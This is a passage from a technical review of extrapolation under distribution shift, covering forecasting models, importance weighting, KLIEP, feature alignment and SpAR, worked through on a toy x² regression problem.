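Forecasting record-breaking weather also appears to require extrapolation. Physics-based weather models solve equations of motion that hold whether or not a record is broken, while AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) discusses an earlier global study that concluded AI models are structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented conditions. Later evidence is more favourable to AI models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and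 FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and that the ranking barely changed at record-breaking thresholds. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that probabilistic AI models missed far fewer heat records than the leading physics-based system.

That second paper's results are compatible with limits on extrapolation. A record temperature in one place may be ordinary in another, so it may still lie within the support of a global model's training data.

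A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in a series, for example in its level or growth rate. No method can forecast a break from the series alone if the earlier values show no sign of it. After a change in level, the differenced series has one unusual value and then returns to its old distribution. After a change in growth rate, the differences have a new distribution, and forecasts stay wrong until the model has enough new data.

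A forecast's own errors can also carry it outside the training range. To forecast many steps ahead, an autoregression usually takes its earlier predictions as inputs. In a linear model with one past value as input, each step multiplies an existing error by the model's coefficient, φ. After 20 steps, the error shrinks to 12% of its original size if φ = 0.9, but grows to 6.7 times its original size if φ = 1.1. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on simulating granular materials, describes how such errors gradually move the inputs away from the training distribution.

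Training a network on its own predictions can reduce this effect. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measured how quickly a small error grows in networks that predict a robot's motion. In networks trained to predict one step ahead from recorded values, the error grew at a rate of +0.61 per second, nearly doubling every second. In networks trained on 32 steps of their own predictions, the rate was −1.38, so the error shrank by about three quarters every second. But the growth rate did not fully determine accuracy. The publicly released version of the simulator had a rate of +0.70 and still made small errors.

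*Autoregressive deep learning for real-time simulation of soft tissue dynamics* (2026) reduced the mean squared error in a simulation of brain tissue during surgery from 1.90 to 0.35 by mixing the network's own predictions into its training inputs. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (Pervez and Locatello, 2026) instead penalised temporary bursts of error growth. Its simulators trained on a few hundred steps and stayed within the training distribution for thousands.

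### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained forecasting models learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. Jain and Sen (2026) explain in *TimesFM-3* that earlier versions produced long forecasts piece by piece, which let errors build up, while the new version produces the whole forecast at once.

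These models usually normalise each series before the network processes it. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, write such a forecaster as

f(x) = s·g((x − m)/s) + m

where x is the recent history, m and s are its mean and standard deviation, and g is the network. Replacing x with ax + b, for any positive a, leaves the input to g unchanged, so f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b. Adding 1,000 to every past value therefore adds 1,000 to the forecast. A new level is not extrapolation for the network, but the formula assumes that the level has no effect on the pattern. A road that is close to its capacity would violate that assumption.

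Bishi and colleagues confirmed this property in Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, apart from small rounding errors, and tested both models on nine shifts in traffic data. The error stayed the same or fell in seven of them, partly because some periods, such as off-peak hours, are easier to predict. In one data set, the switch from weekdays to weekends raised the error by up to 29%, although it was the smallest shift there by the usual measures of distance. Those measures mostly reflect level and scale, which normalisation removes, whereas the weekend changed the daily pattern.

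*TS-Fault* (2026) found a similar weakness when it altered the structure of test series. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the more accurate of 21 models on clean data, but their errors grew by the largest factors on the altered series. The input history can also be longer than those a model saw in pretraining. In *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026), no model improved overall with a longer history, and eight of nine architectures got worse.

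Normalisation does not remove a trend within the history, so the network has to continue it using what it learned in pretraining. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, generated series with known trends and divided the slope of each 24-step forecast by the true slope. For a small version of Chronos, the ratio was 0.80 on linear trends and 0.36 on exponential ones. For exponential smoothing, it was 1.02 and 0.98. At a ratio of 0.80, the forecast in the trend example would be 332 instead of 340.

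Chronos nevertheless had the lowest average error on 36 real series. Flattening a trend improves a forecast when the trend is about to fade. Chronos was the more accurate model for 78% of the series with weak trends but only 44% of those with strong trends.

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that forecasts from Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto were biased towards the historical mean and underestimated exponential growth. Further training on exponential series improved Chronos-2's scores on them by more than 50%, so normalisation does not make such growth impossible to learn. The models also made little use of external drivers. On the Delaware River, flow at one gauge predicts flow 100 miles away about 14 hours later. Adding the first gauge's data cut the error of an 840-parameter linear model by 24%, but Chronos-2's by only 6%. With that data,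 the two models had almost equal errors.

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 simulated series from nine known processes. Over 12 steps, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the error of the best method for a given process and series length. For automatically selected ARIMA models, this ratio was as high as 2.22, or 1.62 without the cases that had only two seasonal cycles. After a jump in level, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 83% to 89% of outcomes, while the classical intervals were about twice as wide and contained nearly all outcomes.

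In longer forecasts, TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 failed on series that grow and then level off near 200. The series had already flattened when the forecasts began, but by step 48 the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3 and 146 for Chronos-2. Repeating the last value gave about an eighth of TimesFM-3's error.

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested TimesFM-3 on 101 US macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after its documented training data. The model's average scaled error was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for ARIMA, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised the model's average error because it continued recent movements too far, including the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. Pretrained models therefore do not always err towards a flat forecast.

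### Networks compared with physical laws

Many physical laws are differential equations, which specify how a quantity changes. For example, the line 100 + 2t satisfies y′ = 2, and the toy function satisfies y″ = 2. For data recorded in steps, differencing once or twice corresponds to taking the first or second derivative. A differential equation extrapolates correctly if the rule of change stays the same outside the observed range.

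In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) attribute networks' poor extrapolation to building blocks that are too similar. Among the functions that fit the data, they prefer those whose differential equations take the fewest bits to write down. They also prove that tanh and sigmoid networks level off exponentially fast outside the training interval, at a rate that depends on the weights.

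They also prove that when a model family's building blocks all satisfy one shared linear differential equation, some smooth function fits the training data closely but differs from every model in the family by as much as one likes. The proof does not cover sigmoid networks, because their building blocks do not share such an equation.

The proposed remedy sums small sigmoid networks of different depths. The table compares its mean squared error outside the training range with that of a standard network.

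| Target | Standard network | Combined networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |
| Electricity data, shortest test window | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| Electricity data, longest test window | 12.2 | 12.0 |

The gain on the electricity data, averaged over three runs, almost disappeared in the longest window. On the tanh target, which levels off like the standard network, the combination was worse.

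Dakhmouche and Gorji tested only small networks. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that pretrained models lose to simple baselines in long-range forecasting, and newer simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues only partly support it. At steps 25 to 48, excluding series that level off, TimesFM-3's error in the worst case was 1.80 times that of the best method, compared with 1.41 times for ARIMA. In the median case, it was 1.06 times for TimesFM-3 and 1.09 times for ARIMA.

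## What do covariate-shift and domain-adaptation methods assume and need?

Domain adaptation methods fit a model using a labelled training set and some data, usually unlabelled inputs, from the test distribution. Most assume covariate shift. The best-understood approach is importance weighting, which counts some training cases more than others so that the training set resembles the test distribution.

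### The importance-weighting identity

The modeller wants a low test risk, which is the average squared error over the test distribution. Let p_tr(x) and p_te(x) be the training and test input densities, and let p_tr(y | x) and p_te(y | x) be the distributions of the output given the input. The test risk of a model f̂ is

R_te = ∫∫ (f̂(x) − y)² p_te(y | x) p_te(x) dy dx

Two substitutions turn this into an average over the training distribution. The first replaces p_te(y | x) with p_tr(y | x), which is valid only under covariate shift. The second replaces p_te(x) with w(x)·p_tr(x), where w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x) is the importance weight. This step requires overlap, because w(x) is undefined wherever test inputs occur and the training density is zero. The result is

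R_te = ∫∫ w(x) (f̂(x) − y)² p_tr(y | x) p_tr(x) dy dx

The right-hand side is a weighted training risk, and the modeller can estimate it from labelled training data:

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

In the toy problem, suppose the test inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. The training density is 1/2 on [0, 2] and the test density is 1 on [1, 2], so the weight is 2 for training points above 1 and 0 for those below. The best straight line is 2x − 2/3 without weights and 3x − 13/6 with them. On the test distribution, the weighted line has a mean squared error of 0.0056, compared with 0.089 for the unweighted line.

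The weighted line gains this accuracy by fitting worse below 1, where its mean squared error is 1.34, compared with 0.089 for the unweighted line. At x = 4 the weighted line predicts about 9.8, still far from the true value of 16. Weighting changes where the line fits well within the support, but adds no information about the function beyond the support.

### When weighting matters

The line needed weights because no straight line equals x². Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed more generally that weights matter when a model is misspecified, meaning that its class does not contain the true function. As the sample grows, the weighted fit then approaches the best model in the class for the test distribution, while the unweighted fit generally approaches a different one. If the class does contain the true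 function, both fits approach it, so weights are unnecessary in large samples.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short argument for the second half of this result, and the argument also works for squared error. At any input x, the expected squared error is (f̂(x) − f(x))² plus the noise variance, so the true function f minimises it. A correctly specified class contains f, which minimises the error at every x and therefore every weighted average of those errors. In the toy problem, a quadratic fitted to exact data is x² with or without weights.

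When the model is correct and the data are noisy, weighting can increase the error. If the true function were y = 2x, with noise of variance σ², the noise would give an unweighted line an average squared error of about 2σ²/n on test inputs in [1, 2]. The weighted line's error would be about 4σ²/n, because it uses only half the points.

Importance weights can matter for selecting a model even when the model is flexible enough that they matter little for fitting it. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, point out that very flexible models have high variance, so the modeller still has to choose how much flexibility to allow. The usual way to choose is cross-validation, but its ordinary score is biased under covariate shift.

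### Networks that fit every training point

Large networks can often fit their training data perfectly. When they do, every squared error is zero, and so is any weighted sum of the errors. All positive importance weights therefore give the same set of perfect fits, and the training procedure determines which of these the network reaches.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weights in classifiers. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but it faded. After enough training, most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The strength of the correction therefore depends on the amount of regularisation, and they had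 no rule for choosing that amount to suit the weights.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, attribute the fading to gradient descent's implicit bias, meaning its tendency to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern on two-dimensional data and on CIFAR-10 images with unequal class sizes.

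This evidence comes from classification with unequal class weights. It applies to regression mainly through the argument about zero errors, which holds for a network that fits its training outputs exactly, including their noise. A network trained with early stopping or strong regularisation still has some error at the training points, so weights can change its fit.

### Estimating the weights

Modellers rarely know the two densities. They could estimate each one and divide, but density estimation is hard with many input variables, and a small error in the denominator can produce a large error in the ratio. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly from the training inputs and a sample of unlabelled test inputs, without using the training outputs.

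Kernel mean matching chooses non-negative weights that make the training inputs match the test inputs on average. It describes each input x by a list of features Φ(x) and minimises

‖(1/n_tr) Σ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_te) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ)‖²

where the xᵢ are the n_tr training inputs and the x′ⱼ are the n_te test inputs. If the features were just x and x², their averages in the toy problem would be 1 and 1.33 for training inputs, and 1.5 and 2.33 for test inputs on [1, 2]. The method would look for weights that raise the first pair of averages to the second. A kernel allows it to match a much larger set of features, often an infinite one, without listing them.

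This method gives weights only at the training inputs, so it has no direct way to score a choice of kernel on held-out test inputs. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues designed the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) to avoid this problem. KLIEP estimates the weight as a function of x, using a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on test inputs:

ŵ(x) = Σ αₗ exp(−‖x − cₗ‖² / 2s²), with every αₗ ≥ 0

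Multiplying ŵ(x) by the training density gives an estimate of the test density. KLIEP makes this estimate as close as possible to the true test density, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Only one term of the divergence depends on ŵ, so the problem reduces to

maximise (1/n_te) Σ log ŵ(x′ⱼ)

subject to (1/n_tr) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1

The objective increases with the weights at test inputs. The constraint makes the estimated test density integrate to one, and without it the weights could grow without limit. Suppose that in the toy problem ŵ equals a below 1 and b above 1. The objective is then log b, and in a large sample the constraint is (a + b)/2 = 1. Under this constraint, the objective is largest at b = 2 and a = 0, which are the correct weights.

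The problem is convex, so any local optimum is global. The modeller chooses the bump width s by fitting ŵ to some of the test inputs and evaluating the objective on the rest. This works even with few training points if test inputs are plentiful. KLIEP assumes that the training density is positive throughout the region of interest.

A third approach trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a probability q(x) that x came from the test sample, the weight is

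w(x) = q(x) / (1 − q(x))

In the toy problem, the test density is twice the training density for inputs above 1, so the ideal classifier gives q = 2/3 there and the formula returns 2. For test inputs on [3, 5], the classifier would give q = 1, and the formula would divide by zero.

Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, studied how much data covariate-shift methods need to estimate the average of a bounded function over the test distribution, a simpler task than regression. For weights from logistic regression, they proved that a sample size proportional to 1/ε⁸ is enough to reduce the error to ε. Halving the error could therefore take 256 times as much data, though less may be enough. The proof assumes that the training and test inputs follow distributions from the same exponential family, such as the normal or gamma family.

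They also noted that estimating the two densities separately can work if the estimates are accurate enough and the modeller discards points with very large estimated density ratios. The standard guarantee for kernel mean matching, they added, is no better than the one for a simpler procedure that fits the function to the training data and then averages its predictions over the test inputs. Kernel mean matching often does better in practice, but that theory does not explain why.

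### Weighted cross-validation

Even exact weights can make a fit unstable if a few training points carry most of the total weight. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, the number of training points n divided by the average squared weight over the training distribution. In the toy problem the average squared weight is 2, so the effective sample size is n/2.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size much more in Sugiyama and colleagues' example of weak extrapolation, where training inputs centre on 1 and test inputs on 2. The largest weight is about 29 and the average squared weight is about 15, so 150 training points have an effective sample size of about 10.

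One remedy is to replace w(x) with w(x)^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives an unweighted fit, and λ = 1 gives full weighting. Values in between correct less for the shift than full weighting but give a more stable fit. The best λ depends on the noise, the shift and how badly the model is misspecified, so the modeller has to choose it from data.

Ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable under covariate shift because it averages errors over the training distribution. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out error by w(x). By the same identity as before, this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the test risk. Some bias remains because each fit leaves out part of the data. The proof holds for any loss function, model and fitting method, as long as the weights are known.

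In the experiment, the true function was sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx), and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25. Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines with eleven exponents from 0 to 1, chose one by 10-fold cross-validation, and repeated this 1,000 times with new samples.

| How the exponent was chosen | Mean test error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 0.086 |
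| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| True test error (not available in practice) | 0.069 | 0.011 |

The noise in the test outputs alone contributes 0.0625, so weighted cross-validation came close to the best possible result. Ordinary cross-validation mostly measured the fit around x = 1, where the unweighted line does well.

These figures assume known densities. When Sugiyama and colleagues instead estimated the densities using 100 unlabelled test inputs, the error was only slightly larger. Density estimation is easy in this case because there is only one input variable and the distributions are normal.

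### Aligning features

Another family of methods, feature alignment, changes how the model represents its inputs instead of weighting the training cases. It trains a network to predict well on labelled training data while making its features for training and test inputs hard to tell apart. *Out of the Ordinary* (Eyre, Creager and colleagues, 2023) describes two standard versions. DANN trains a second network to classify features as coming from training or test inputs, and trains the main network to make that classification harder. Deep CORAL penalises differences between the training and test features in their means, variances and correlations.

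The usual justification is a bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier h from some class of classifiers,

test error of h ≤ training error of h + distance + joint error

Here both errors are averages over the full distributions, not over a finite sample.

- The training error is the share of cases from the training distribution that h gets wrong. Labelled data are enough to estimate it.
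- The distance compares how often two classifiers from the class disagree on training inputs and on test inputs. It is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. Unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate it.
- The joint error is the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Estimating it requires test labels.

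The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves the joint error. On test inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on test inputs exceeds the rate on training inputs by at most the distance. On training inputs, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

For regression, the distance can use average differences between predictions instead of rates of disagreement. It is then often infinite unless the class limits the size of its functions. For example, two lines that differ by c·x have a root-mean-square difference of 1.15c on [0, 2] and 1.53c on [1, 2], and the gap between these two values grows without limit as c increases.

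Feature alignment reduces the distance, but it can increase the other two terms. In the toy problem with test inputs on [1, 2], the feature u = |x − 1| is uniform on [0, 1] for both training and test inputs, so the alignment is perfect. But x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 now have the same feature value, although their outputs are 0.25 and 2.25. The best single function of u for the training and test inputs together, weighted equally, is 1 + u², which has a mean squared error of 1.33 on the test inputs, while a quadratic in x could fit both sets with no error.

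Here the modeller would see from the large training error that something was wrong. But if the test inputs lay outside the training support, a harmful alignment could leave the training error at zero.

### Spectral adaptation for regression

Eyre and colleagues developed the Spectral Adapted Regressor (SpAR) specifically for regression. It adjusts only a network's last layer, which is usually a linear regression on the network's features. Their analysis assumes that the true output is linear in those features and that every test feature vector is a combination of training ones.

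Under these assumptions the only error comes from noise in the training outputs. Consider the directions in feature space along which the data vary. Let aⱼ be the sum of squares of the training features along direction j, and bⱼ the same for the test features. If the main directions of variation are the same in both samples, the expected total squared error over the test set is

σ² Σ bⱼ / aⱼ

The general formula also accounts for the angles between the two sets of directions. If the inputs vary little along a direction in training but a lot in testing, that direction contributes a very large term, because the training data barely determine its coefficient and the test inputs multiply the error in it. Eyre and colleagues call this spectral inflation.

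SpAR removes such directions from the regression. Removing direction j eliminates its noise term but adds cⱼ²bⱼ to the error, where cⱼ is the true coefficient along it. Since cⱼ is unknown, SpAR uses the fitted coefficient and keeps a direction only if that coefficient is large relative to its standard error (more than about 3.3 times in the experiments). The amount of test variation, bⱼ, cancels out of this comparison, so the unlabelled test inputs affect the result only through the directions they define.

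Dropping a direction, as SpAR does, prevents extreme predictions but can't recover an effect that the training data don't show. In a simulation with two inputs, the training inputs had a variance of 5 along the first axis and 0.00001 along the second, while the test inputs had variances of 1 and 40. Ordinary least squares had a total squared error of about 2.5 million on average. SpAR reduced this to 2.8 when the output depended almost entirely on the first axis. When the output depended almost entirely on the second, SpAR's error was 159,000, about the same as predicting zero everywhere.

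Eyre and colleagues also compared SpAR with feature alignment on three image tasks. Two were to predict the rotation angle of clothing and of chairs, and the third was to predict an index of household wealth from satellite images.

| Method | Clothing, error | Chairs, error | Wealth, correlation | Wealth, correlation in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.155 | 6.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
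| DANN | 0.177 | 6.44 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Deep CORAL | 0.167 | 5.98 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary training, then SpAR | 0.154 | 6.75 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

Alignment did better than ordinary training on the chairs, where the training set contained only some of the rotation angles, but worse on the other two tasks. SpAR never did worse in these comparisons, but its gains were small. In the worst group of the wealth data, the improvement was about 0.01, much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.1 across data splits.

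### Large and unbounded weights

Much of the theory of importance weighting assumes that the weights never exceed some limit B. In that case, the identity gives a simple guarantee for any model, weighted or not. Measuring error by the squared difference from the true function,

test error = average of w(x)(f̂(x) − f(x))² over training inputs ≤ B × training error

In the toy problem B is 2, so a model that learns x² accurately on [0, 2] must also be accurate on [1, 2]. With bounded weights, a flexible model whose training error shrinks to zero therefore needs no correction once it has enough data. If B is large, though, it may need far more data to reach a given test error.

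Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023) developed this theory for kernel ridge regression, a kernel method with a penalty on large functions. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) summarises the main results. If the weights are bounded, the unweighted method learns at the same rate as it would without a shift. If the weights are unbounded but their average square is finite, a weighted version that caps the largest weights is nearly optimal, provided the modeller knows the true weights. Weighting is sometimes necessary because, for some pairs of distributions, a constrained form of unweighted kernel regression learns more slowly on the test distribution than on the training distribution.

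Weights can easily be unbounded even when overlap holds. If the training inputs have density e^(−x) for x > 0 and the test inputs have density x·e^(−x), the weight is x, which has no upper limit. Overlap holds because training inputs can occur at every positive x, but they become rarer relative to test inputs as x grows.

Xu, Yu and Huang proved that an unweighted model can still do well if very large weights are rare enough. When the probability of a weight above t falls at least exponentially with t, the test error is at most about log n times the training error, plus a small remainder. Large weights are more common for two normal distributions with equal variances and different means, so the factor is larger, but it still grows more slowly than any power of n.

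They tested this on small networks with five inputs and two outputs. The training and test inputs followed different gamma distributions, which gave unbounded importance weights. The average squared weight was 6, so 3,000 training points had an effective sample size of 500. One set of networks used no importance weights, another used the true ones, and a third used weights estimated using 500 unlabelled test inputs. The table gives the mean squared error on the test distribution, averaged over 100 repetitions.

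| Training points | Noise | No weights | True weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.623 | 0.819 | 2.080 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.332 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 0.480 | 0.851 | 1.344 |

The unweighted network did best in every setting, even compared with networks trained using the true weights. This fits Shimodaira's result, since a flexible network can closely approximate the true function, so weighting mostly adds variance. It is also consistent with the sinc experiment, where the model was a straight line that could not follow the curve. The shift still increased the network's error, and weighting did not fix this. With 3,000 points and low noise, the unweighted network's error on the training distribution was 0.032, about a quarter of its test error.

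Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, address the estimation of unbounded weights. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the test density with a mixture of both densities:

φ(x) = p_te(x) / ((1 − α)·p_tr(x) + α·p_te(x))

This ratio never exceeds 1/α, so it is easier to estimate. The method then caps the estimate and converts it back with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ). In the toy problem with α = 1/2, φ is 4/3 for inputs above 1, and the conversion returns the correct weight of 2. Where the training density is zero, φ equals 1/α and the conversion divides by zero, so the method still needs overlap.

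Liu and colleagues proved that regression with these weights can learn almost as fast as regression with the true ones, if there are enough unlabelled inputs. The guarantee requires both φ and the true function to be smooth. For the least smooth φ that the theory covers, the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution must grow as the square of the number of labelled points. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled points would require about a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

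Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model for each of many values of the exponent λ and average the fits, rather than selecting one value. They choose the proportions to minimise an estimate of the test error. If the linear model is misspecified, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of those fits. If the model is correct, unweighted least squares has the lowest expected test error of any mixture, and the procedure puts nearly all its weight on exponents close to zero.

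This second result requires the variance penalty to grow with the sample size, so the more natural fixed penalty does not guarantee it. The theory also assumes that the weights are bounded and estimated accurately enough. The procedure does not require knowing in advance whether the model is correct, but it still requires overlap and unlabelled test inputs.

The table lists what each method needs besides labelled training data. In their standard theory, all the methods except feature alignment also assume covariate shift, and all of those except SpAR also assume overlap.

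| Method | Further assumptions | Further data |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting with known weights | average squared weight not too large | both input densities, or their ratio |
| Kernel mean matching | bounded weights, and a true function that suits the kernel | unlabelled test inputs |
| KLIEP | a sum of Gaussian bumps can approximate the weights | unlabelled test inputs |
| Classifier-based weights | accurate probabilities from the classifier | unlabelled test inputs |
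| Weighted cross-validation | accurate weights | known densities, or unlabelled test inputs |
| Feature alignment | one model on the aligned features is accurate for both distributions | unlabelled test inputs during training |
| SpAR | output linear in the features, and test features that are combinations of training ones | unlabelled test inputs after training |
| Relative ratio with capping | smooth relative ratio and true function, very large weights rare | many unlabelled inputs from both distributions |
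| Averaging over exponents | bounded weights | unlabelled test inputs |
| Flexible model without weights | very large weights rare, and a class that can approximate the true function | none |

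## Why do covariate-shift methods not help without unlabelled test inputs?

Most of the methods in the last table need unlabelled test inputs, and they also need training inputs wherever there are test inputs. Having no unlabelled test inputs and having no training inputs in the test region are different problems, although they are easy to confuse.

An estate agent moving to a new town can't tell which past sales should count more without a list of the houses there. This is a case of missing information. Suppose the agent has the list, but every house on it is larger than any the agent has sold. The agent then knows which houses to price but has no sale prices for houses of that size. A longer list would not help, because the problem is missing overlap between the past sales and the new houses.

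Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* that the standard methods assume that the whole test input distribution is available and that its support lies inside the training support. Pfister and Bühlmann also note the second assumption, and add that it excludes extrapolation.

### Missing information

Without test inputs, each method lacks a quantity that its formula needs.

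| Method | Quantity that needs test inputs |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | the test density, which is the numerator of w(x) |
| KLIEP | the average of log ŵ(x) over the test inputs |
| Kernel mean matching | the average features of the test inputs |
| Classifier-based weights | the second of the two samples to tell apart |
| Feature alignment | the difference between training and test features |
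| SpAR | the directions along which the test features vary |
| Weighted cross-validation | the weight of each held-out error |
| Weighted conformal prediction | the weights of the held-out errors and of the new input |

(Conformal prediction turns the errors on held-out data into an interval for a new output. The weighted version corrects the interval for covariate shift.)

Without unlabelled test inputs, KLIEP would be left with only the constraint that the weights average 1 over the training inputs. Infinitely many weight functions satisfy it, including w(x) = 1 everywhere, which gives the unweighted fit.

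The modeller can either accept the unweighted fit or guess the test distribution. Suppose that in the toy problem the model is a straight line and the test inputs will be uniform on either [0, 1] or [1, 2]. The unweighted line has a mean squared error of 0.089 on both intervals. Weighting for [1, 2] reduces the error to 0.0056 if that guess is right and raises it to 1.34 if it is wrong. Weighting therefore lowers the expected error only if the guess has more than about a 94% chance of being right.

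The average of a line's errors on the two intervals is its error on [0, 2], which is at least 0.089 for any line. Any line chosen before seeing test inputs therefore has an error of at least 0.089 on one of the intervals. This is 16 times the error that a modeller who knew the interval could achieve.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates a theorem of the same kind for classification. The inputs are three points, x, z and their midpoint, 0. The correct labels are 1 for x and z, and 0 for the midpoint. A third of the training inputs fall on each point. Half of the test inputs fall on the midpoint, and the other half fall either all on x or all on z. The learner must return a linear classifier, which divides the space with a flat boundary. No such classifier labels all three points correctly, because if x and z are on the same side of the boundary, so is the midpoint.

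Every classifier the learner could pick has an error of at least 1/2 on one of the two test distributions. This remains true with unlimited labelled data, even though the labels have no noise and the training data cover every test point. With a single test input at x or z, the learner would know which point to classify correctly.

The theorem depends on the restriction to linear classifiers. A learner that could return any function could memorise the three labels, just as a quadratic fits x² on both halves of [0, 2]. Lacking test inputs therefore harms misspecified models most. A flexible model with enough data does not need them if the importance weights are bounded, though assuming a bound means assuming something about the test distribution.

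### Missing overlap

Suppose the modeller does have test inputs, and they are uniform on [1, 3]. Both densities equal 1/2 where they are positive, so the weight is 1 for training inputs above 1 and 0 for those below. No training inputs represent the test inputs above 2.

The true weights now average 1/2 over the training distribution, because the average weight equals the share of the test distribution that lies inside the training support. With full overlap they would average 1, as KLIEP's constraint requires. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives the share outside the support a separate term in its error bound. Its algorithm assumes that this term is small, but here half of the test distribution lies outside the support.

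The weighted fit is the same line, 3x − 13/6, as for test inputs on [1, 2], because the training points and their relative weights are the same. The weighted training estimate of the line's error is 0.0028. The line's true test error is about 0.67, or 240 times as much, because half of the test inputs are above 2, where the mean squared error is 1.34, and these inputs contribute nothing to the estimate. Dividing the estimate by the average weight gives 0.0056, which is correct for test inputs on [1, 2] but leaves out those above 2. Weighted cross-validation has the same fault, because every held-out point is also in [0, 2].

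The weighted line still does better than the unweighted one, whose test error is 2.42, but only by luck, because x² happens to keep rising after x = 2. The earlier rival function x² + c·max(0, x − 2)² with c = −8 equals x² up to x = 2 but turns downwards soon after.

| True function | Unweighted line, test error | Weighted line, test error |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 2.42 | 0.67 |
| x² − 8·max(0, x − 2)² | 1.44 | 3.03 |

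The two functions produce the same training data and have the same test inputs, so each method returns the same model for both functions. Weighting reduces the error for one function and doubles it for the other.

If the test inputs are uniform on [3, 4], every true weight is zero. The weighted training error is then zero for every line, so minimising it does not determine which line to choose.

Estimated weights can hide the problem. Sugiyama and colleagues' convergence proof for KLIEP assumes overlap and a density ratio that stays between two positive limits, but software runs without checking either condition. Suppose it places one Gaussian bump of width 0.5 at x = 3.5. The bump is tiny throughout [0, 2], but KLIEP's constraint scales the weights up until they average 1, so their average doesn't show that the test inputs lie elsewhere. A training point at 2 then has 33 times the weight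 of one at 1.5, and the model mainly fits the data near the upper edge of the training range.

Kernel mean matching gives clearer evidence of missing overlap. For test inputs on [1, 3], the average of x² is 4.33. The squares of the training inputs are at most 4, so weights that average 1 can't match that average, and a mismatch remains even at the best solution. A classifier trained to distinguish training from test inputs would identify the test inputs above 2 with certainty. The modeller can therefore use unlabelled test inputs to detect missing overlap, which is a good reason to collect them even when they cannot improve the fit.

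Feature alignment can make the lack of overlap disappear from view. Suppose the test inputs are uniform on [2, 4], and a network learns the feature

u = 2 − |x − 2|

This leaves the training inputs unchanged and folds the test inputs back onto [0, 2]. The feature is then uniform on [0, 2] in both samples, so they are perfectly aligned, and predicting u² gives zero training error. At x = 4, however, the feature and the prediction are both 0, while the correct answer is 16. The mean squared error on the test inputs is about 85, compared with 21 for the unweighted straight line. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives another example in which aligned features and a small training error do not ensure a small test error.

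According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning typically have test inputs that the training data do not cover.

### Why more test inputs do not reveal the function

A test input is a draw from the test input distribution, so it carries information about the true function f only if the modeller believes that the distribution and f are related.

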